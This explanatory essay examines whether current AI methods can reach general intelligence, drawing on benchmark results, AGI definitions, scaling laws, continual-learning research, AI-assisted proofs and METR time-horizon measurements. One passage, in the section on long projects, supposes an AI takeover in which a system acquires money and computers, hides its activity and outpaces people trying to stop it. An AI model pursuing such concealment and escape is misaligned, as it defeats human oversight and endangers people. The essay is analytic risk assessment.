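OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. Within eight months, the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. A later audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must also have passed broken tasks amounting to roughly a tenth or more of the total. Some tests, for example, were lax enough to accept an incomplete fix.

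A sceptic can fairly conclude that a score of 80% does not mean that a model can solve 80% of programming problems. The rise in scores is harder to dismiss, because the test had the same broken tasks when the best score was 23.3%. Those tasks cannot explain most of the increase by themselves, so either the models had improved or they had seen more of the answers.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to prevent models from succeeding by memory. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first two versions of the test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Remembering the answer to one puzzle helps little with the next, because the rule changes. On ARC-AGI-2,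 the best frontier model scored 3.0% in May 2025. OpenAI reports a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. Each game has a series of levels, and the player has to discover without instructions what each action does, what counts as winning, and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player rotates, extends and retracts coloured mechanisms. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games require only basic knowledge that all people share, and humans can solve every one of them. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. It compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median among the people who completed that level, so a model that wins by trying everything scores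 badly.

At the test's release, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that newer models did no better that spring. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes each game state to the model and determines how much of the history it can see. The table shows how much the harness affects scores. Anyone can play the public games, but ARC Prize keeps the "semi-private" ones unpublished.

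| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these features help. Under ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time from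 a record of its moves and some brief notes. The oldest moves also disappeared once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness fixed both problems. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is unfair because the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW made the same comparison, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It points out that with the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness, 62.7%. The fair comparison is between 0.50% and 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in six months.

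The 99.9% matters more, however, for judging whether a threatening system is possible, because anyone building one would give it the best memory software available. OpenAI also uses these memory settings in its ordinary products, so they are not special aids for playing ARC Prize's games. The top entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* deserves more suspicion. Its creators built their own harness and reported a score of 100% in July 2026, but they used the public games, which any developer can study in advance.

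### Is that general intelligence?

Astra finished the games, and with the Provider Adapter it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after models could complete the games. In ARC Prize's replays, Astra invents a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and uses it to track rules and plan moves. This looks much more like learning the games than remembering them.

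It also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would fail at problems absent from their training material. They could reply that a game with fixed rules is what they call a logic system, and that they never denied machines could master those. ARC Prize has a similar reservation. It calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the test's games have predictable mechanics and definite goals, while the real world is far more open-ended. It had already warned at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra has not yet done.

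These scores call for caution for two other reasons. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, which would make the unpublished games more familiar than ARC Prize intended. ARC Prize also designs its tests to expose the remaining gap between humans and current models, so scores on each new version start very low. A rise from near zero shows that one gap has closed, but it exaggerates how much models have improved overall. An index by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, rose much more steadily. The best model's score on it went from 156 in February 2026 to 162 in June, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 had barely begun to rise by the spring.

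### An attempt to score generality itself

No single game or exam covers most cognitive tasks, so some researchers have tried to test every main kind of ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophic risk from AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. They then adapt human tests to measure ten broad abilities in machines, each worth 10 points.

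| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The totals suggest that GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI, but they depend heavily on how the group chose to add up the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights turn intelligence into a flat checklist. A system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points for speed even if it cannot retain anything new, and he doubts that such a system could be called generally intelligent. More broadly, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the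 theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves researchers to decide how to adapt the tests, what memory aids to allow and how to combine the results.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. Taken literally, this would make the lowest score the total, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and hide the obvious progress between them. Neither way of combining the scores is clearly right, so the profile is more informative than any total. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its scores are too old to describe the best current models.

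The profile does help explain why good results can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strength to cover for a weakness. For instance, developers make up for missing long-term memory by letting a model keep a huge amount of text in view at once. They argue that this is inefficient and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. The Provider Adapter's condensed history is a similar workaround. It was enough for ARC-AGI-3, but a small game doesn't require remembering events from a month earlier.

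### Uneven ability

Researchers often call the abilities of current models "jagged", meaning that a model may excel at a hard task and fail at one that seems much easier. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd rates current systems as superhuman at reading and recalling text and as expert at coding tasks that take several hours, but they still lack other abilities people expect of AGI. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's games.

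Models learn most readily where training data are plentiful, which has little to do with what people find easy. A person who could solve an open problem in mathematics would almost certainly manage a simple puzzle game, but a model might not. We therefore can't safely infer general capability from a few brilliant results, or general incompetence from a silly mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because its harness kept erasing its reasoning, so a sceptic would have been wrong to take the score as a fixed limit of the model.

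Rising scores on a single benchmark are weak evidence of generality, especially if the problems are public. Large gains on unfamiliar problems, by a model that can also program and do mathematics, are much stronger evidence. They make it hard to argue that a current system is just a collection of separate narrow skills. But they do not show that such a system could cope with most of what people do, which includes work with vague goals and no score, and projects that last months.

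A system can also be dangerous without being equally good at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, such as a system that can engineer and produce a new pandemic pathogen or one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems. Poor hearing would hardly limit either system. A missing ability would protect people only if the attack required it and the system could not get it from a tool, another program or a human helper.

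## Can present methods produce the missing abilities?

Some prominent researchers think language models lack abilities that more training of the same kind will never supply. LeCun says they have no working model of the physical world, and Marcus says they cannot reason dependably with abstract rules. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), stresses that a model stops learning when its training ends, as do Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Critics also complain that models need far more examples to learn from than people do.

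### What more data and computing power can buy

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L measures how badly the model predicts the next token, N is how many adjustable numbers it has, and D is how many tokens it trains on. Halving the second term takes about 8 times as many adjustable numbers, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text. Doing both takes about 90 times as much computing power, because the computing power needed grows with N × D. Epoch AI later refitted the curve and got a figure nearer 50. The 1.69 remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable.

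The formula predicts average error, but nobody has a similar formula for when a particular ability will appear. A critic can therefore accept the formula and still argue that some ability does little to reduce the error, or that text doesn't contain what a model would need to learn that ability.

Training text is also running short. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is roughly 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and twelve times that amount would exceed the estimated stock.

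Computing power has more room to grow. In another 2024 study, Epoch AI judged that by 2030 a developer could do a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, with electricity and chip supply as the tightest limits. It expected the largest sites to have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by then, and in September 2026 it estimated that the largest site in operation had about 0.95 gigawatts. Money may limit growth sooner. According to the Financial Times, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Four more years of such growth would bring the total to about $7 trillion a year, over a fifth of what the US economy now produces. The growth will have to slow, though perhaps not before developers have the computing power they need.

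Developers have found a partial way around the shortage of text. They have a model attempt many mathematics or programming problems, let an automatic checker mark the answers, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. This needs no human text beyond the problems, but the model learns slowly. Karpathy compares it to sucking supervision through a straw, because an attempt that runs to thousands of steps may be marked only right or wrong at the end, which doesn't show which steps were good. The method also works best where a checker exists.

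### A model of the physical world

LeCun thinks text is the wrong training data. A four-year-old can clear a table without having read anything. LeCun estimates that a child that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes a second. That is about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

Training the same kind of model on video would not obviously solve the problem. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but a video has an enormous number of possible next frames. A model trained to predict every pixel tends to average those frames into a blur. LeCun proposes that a model should instead predict an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out details such as the movement of each leaf, and choose actions by predicting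 what each would lead to.

His former colleagues at Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on just 62 hours of recordings from robots. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen before. On IntPhys 2, a test of judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, people did almost perfectly, while the best models of 2025 mostly did little better than guessing.

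These results support LeCun's view that language models were missing something. But V-JEPA 2 is also a neural network that learns by prediction, so the results don't suggest that the missing ability is out of reach. In September 2026 LeCun still said that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He could be right about that whether somebody adds the missing ability soon or much later.

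### Learning after training

Patel asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves. The teacher then gives the next student, who has never touched the instrument, written notes on what went wrong. Patel thinks nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes, and that people who use language models are in the teacher's position. A model can use whatever is in the current conversation, but the numbers set during its training don't change, so afterwards it keeps only what somebody has saved as text.

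The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but neural networks do this badly. Training on a new task changes numbers that older skills depend on, so the network may lose those skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Networks also gradually lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of pairs of image categories, one pair after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler kind of model. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units.

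In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton objected that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result and corrects its expectations. A language model in use has no goal in the world, he argued, so nothing that happens next can count as success or failure. His argument applies less to models that developers have trained by reward on programming tasks, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't. But that learning also stops before release.

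Researchers have made some progress. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. It then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone, but it still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a system that keeps training on the one problem it is trying to solve. This system produced better results than earlier AI systems on a mathematical problem and on writing fast code. Neither system accumulates skills over months as an employee does.

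Patel himself does not call this a permanent barrier. In 2025 he gave even odds that an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, and Karpathy thought AGI was about a decade away. Meanwhile, developers release new models every few months and could include in each what people learned from using the last. Saved notes can also help a lot, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's games suggest.

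### Learning from few examples

The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen3's training text was several hundred thousand times as long. If models need that much because they learn shallow patterns, they will do badly wherever examples are scarce. Overpowering humanity is such a case, because there are no records of successful attempts for a model to learn from.

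The comparison is somewhat unfair, because evolution prepared the child's brain and nothing similar prepared the network. A trained model may also learn new things much faster than it learned its first language. Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit of such a book comes from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. So models can learn from a few hundred examples but make poor use of stated rules, which is close to Marcus's complaint.

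### Abstract reasoning

Marcus has made that complaint since the 1990s. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. A person would guess that the rule is to repeat the input. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but given an odd number such as 1111, it answered 1110. It had learned each digit separately, and the last digit was always 0 in training. Marcus argues that a reasoner needs variables, as in algebra, where "y = x" holds whatever x is. He thinks developers should combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

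In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. They reported that the models did well with a few disks but failed almost completely by ten, even when the prompt contained the method. Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy replied that writing out so many moves hit limits on answer length, and that models could easily write a program that solves the puzzle. The length limits do not fully explain the failure, because the models shortened their reasoning on the harder puzzles while they still had plenty of room. But a model that can write and run a program already has the combination Marcus recommends.

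### Can models do more than recombine?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes a language model as stitching together pieces of language from its training data without reference to meaning. If that is all a model does, it should fail at unsolved mathematical problems.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 comes close to such a test. Mathematicians wrote its research-level problems for the test and left most of them unpublished. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The first score is on the original 50 problems. The second is on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI released after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems can lower scores, but they could hardly explain a score as low as 5%. A bigger reservation is that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and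 can see many of the problems, all of which have known answers.

Open problems are a stricter test, and the first claims to have solved them were overstated. Late in 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the more than 1,000 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), the model had searched the internet and found existing solutions that other people had overlooked. The company Harmonic then announced that its model had proved Erdős problem 124 in six hours. The proof was correct, but it was for the easier of two versions of the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out a condition when he stated that version, so the answer followed from a known result. In January 2026, Tao accepted that AI had solved another of the problems, number 728, more or less on its own.

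On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American's report that nearly every manuscript came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Each of these took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in computer science, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that mathematicians had not confirmed it when the manuscripts were released.

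About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that it has since revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, without which nobody can work out how often it succeeds. Even so, the Lean proofs alone cover more than 150 families of results,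 too many to dismiss as luck.

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but not that an accompanying paper is right or that the ideas are new. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the solution's Lean code does not match its paper, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI's model used the approach he and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been pursuing with AI tools. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, but the dispute makes this result poor evidence of originality. OpenAI's later claim to have proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, from mathematical physics, is not yet evidence because the company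 has withheld the 1,147-page proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important unsolved problem in their field.

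Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they ruled out a trick. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026) describes a widely shared attempt to refute the proof, but reports that it has held up for the experts.

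As of December no journal had published a complete account of the proof that people can read, and James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, said that no human fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its normal rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

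Claude's share of the credit is harder to settle. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but thinks current AI could not have managed it alone. He points out that it relied on Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds of people or more spent years building and which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compares it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not generalise to much else.

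Marcus is right that Claude did not work alone. His comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because IBM built Deep Blue for chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers letters. His point that Claude relied on symbolic tools also counts against the sceptic, because it shows that a language model can use such tools to make up for unreliable reasoning. He adds that he has heard of no new techniques in the proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the proof's "new ideas".

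Most human proofs start from known results and apply known rules, so the objection that this proof only recombines known mathematics would, in a sense, apply to them too. If recombining can produce a proof that eluded mathematicians for 167 years, being limited to it would not make an AI system safe.

A better objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, agrees that it is, but he expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He and Marcus therefore disagree mainly about how much can be tested. People can test software and many attacks on it, but nobody can quickly test a plan to win over a government.

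### How have earlier predictions fared?

LeCun's 2022 example of an object on a moving table failed within a few years because text turned out to contain enough indirect information about tables. In March 2022, Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT appeared eight months later. Marcus says critics misread him, because he meant that larger networks alone would not fix made-up facts and unreliable reasoning. Those faults have persisted, and developers did add tools and new kinds of training. But progress continued without the slowdown that the title led many readers to expect.

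People without a theory to defend also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median expert put the chance at 8.6% and the median superforecaster at 2.3%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. Anthropic had said in August that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to one, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

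Marcus has also made a prediction that anyone will be able to score. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, that AI would be unable to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage $20,000 if he does. The tasks are to:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
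- write accurate short biographies
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Recent models have clearly come closer to doing the last task and to learning new games. AI must produce the prize-worthy book, screenplay and discovery with little or no human involvement, which would probably exclude the Riemann proof. Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win the bet, so he needs AI to produce at least one of those three works. Marcus could therefore win even if AI became extremely capable at everything else.

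Optimists have a poor record too. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The first took until 1997 and the second much longer. In 1965 Simon repeated his forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Fisher and Severini (2025) give an earlier example in *Making AI Inevitable*. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal production and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about the future of AI rest largely on such assumptions about how technology develops, and much less on technical facts.

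A more recent forecast, *AI 2027*, did better. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published this scenario, which describes AI research becoming automated in 2027, in April 2025. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the events they had described were on schedule. The grading was not independent, and the boldest predictions could not yet be checked.

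Failed predictions of a barrier lower the probability that one exists, but by less than people may think. Suppose someone starts 50% sure that present methods cannot produce one of ten abilities, and thinks each is equally likely to be the exception. If models then acquire seven of them, the probability that a barrier remains falls from 50% to about 23% (0.15/0.65). But the probability that the next ability is the barrier rises from 5% to about 8%. Both figures should be higher if models acquire the easier abilities first, as they probably do.

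We can therefore learn more from why each prediction failed. LeCun was wrong about what text contains, and the forecasters misjudged how quickly models would improve at problems with checkable answers. Neither mistake is strong evidence about learning after training. Released models still learn nothing lasting from their work unless someone saves it or trains them again, and researchers can only partly fix the problems that arise when training continues. Simon and Newell's optimistic forecast about a theorem shows that a prediction can be half a century off on timing and still be right about what is possible.

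## Can AI agents carry out long projects reliably?

A model that can prove theorems might still be unable to take over the world, because a takeover would be a long project in which one mistake, such as a careless message, could expose the plan. The system would have to acquire money and computers, hide what it was doing, and stay ahead of people trying to stop it, probably for months.

### Do small errors compound?

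LeCun has argued since 2023 that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because their errors compound. Suppose a model has probability e of making a fatal mistake at each step, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. Its chance of completing n steps is then (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, but 5,000 steps only about 0.7% of the time. LeCun counts every token as a step, so 5,000 steps is fewer than 4,000 words of text.

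The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the error rate. With a 0.01% chance of error per step, the model completes 5,000 steps about 61% of the time. A model that makes a mistake every thousand steps does equally well if it notices and fixes nine out of ten of them. Current models do often correct themselves. They may write far more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning before they answer a hard question, and abandon several approaches as they do. Claude would have had no hope of proving the Riemann hypothesis if every mistake had ruined the proof, but it could redo any step that Lean rejected.

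LeCun's formula is therefore only as accurate as its estimate of how often agents make mistakes they cannot recover from. Researchers have to measure that rate on real tasks.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which measures an agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human.

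METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts the same task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%.

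A two-hour horizon means that the agent has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
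| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the intervals in the last three rows from METR's data file. Between the two releases, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter, so the earlier and later rows are not perfectly comparable. The discrepancy is small compared with the increase in horizons, which was more than 250-fold in three years.

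The measured speed of the trend depends on the starting year. METR found that the horizon doubled about every 196 days (roughly seven months) between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days measured from 2023, and every 89 days measured from 2024. Its corrected figure for the period since 2023 is 129 days, a little over four months. Kwa and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to greater reliability and to better reasoning, tool use and adaptation to mistakes. If they are right, the error rate e in LeCun's argument has been falling fast.

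METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because, as The Decoder notes, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The long tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This would make the measured time horizons of the best agents too long.

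The tasks are also nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In METR (2026), one of the method's main authors warns that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that horizons may also be growing exponentially in fields where AI has shorter horizons, and could reach days or weeks there within about five years.

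A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that METR's chart ends with Mythos Preview in May 2026, so it contains no horizon for the models that finished ARC Prize's games or wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts.

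### A half-life for agents

A 50% horizon says little about whether an agent is dependable. For that we need to know how its success rate changes on shorter and longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (measured in human time), however far it has got. Survival analysts, who study how long things last before they fail, call this a constant hazard. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so h is the agent's half-life, and its chance of success on a task of length t is:

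S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The formula would follow if a task were a chain of small subtasks and failing any of them ruined the whole task, which is LeCun's argument applied to minutes instead of tokens. But Ord estimated the failure rate from agents' actual results, so h already accounts for any mistakes they correct along the way.

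The formula also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32h, the 90% horizon about a seventh of h, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Ord's prediction. METR originally gave it a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, from which Ord's prediction implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The gap has since narrowed because METR enlarged its set of tasks and corrected its curve, but the newer 80% horizons are still shorter than predicted for every model Metavert lists.

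| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's formula | 80% horizon according to METR | 95% interval for METR's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 21–105 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 32–132 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes | 27–170 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes | 52–159 minutes |
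| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes | 24–109 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes | 96–402 minutes |

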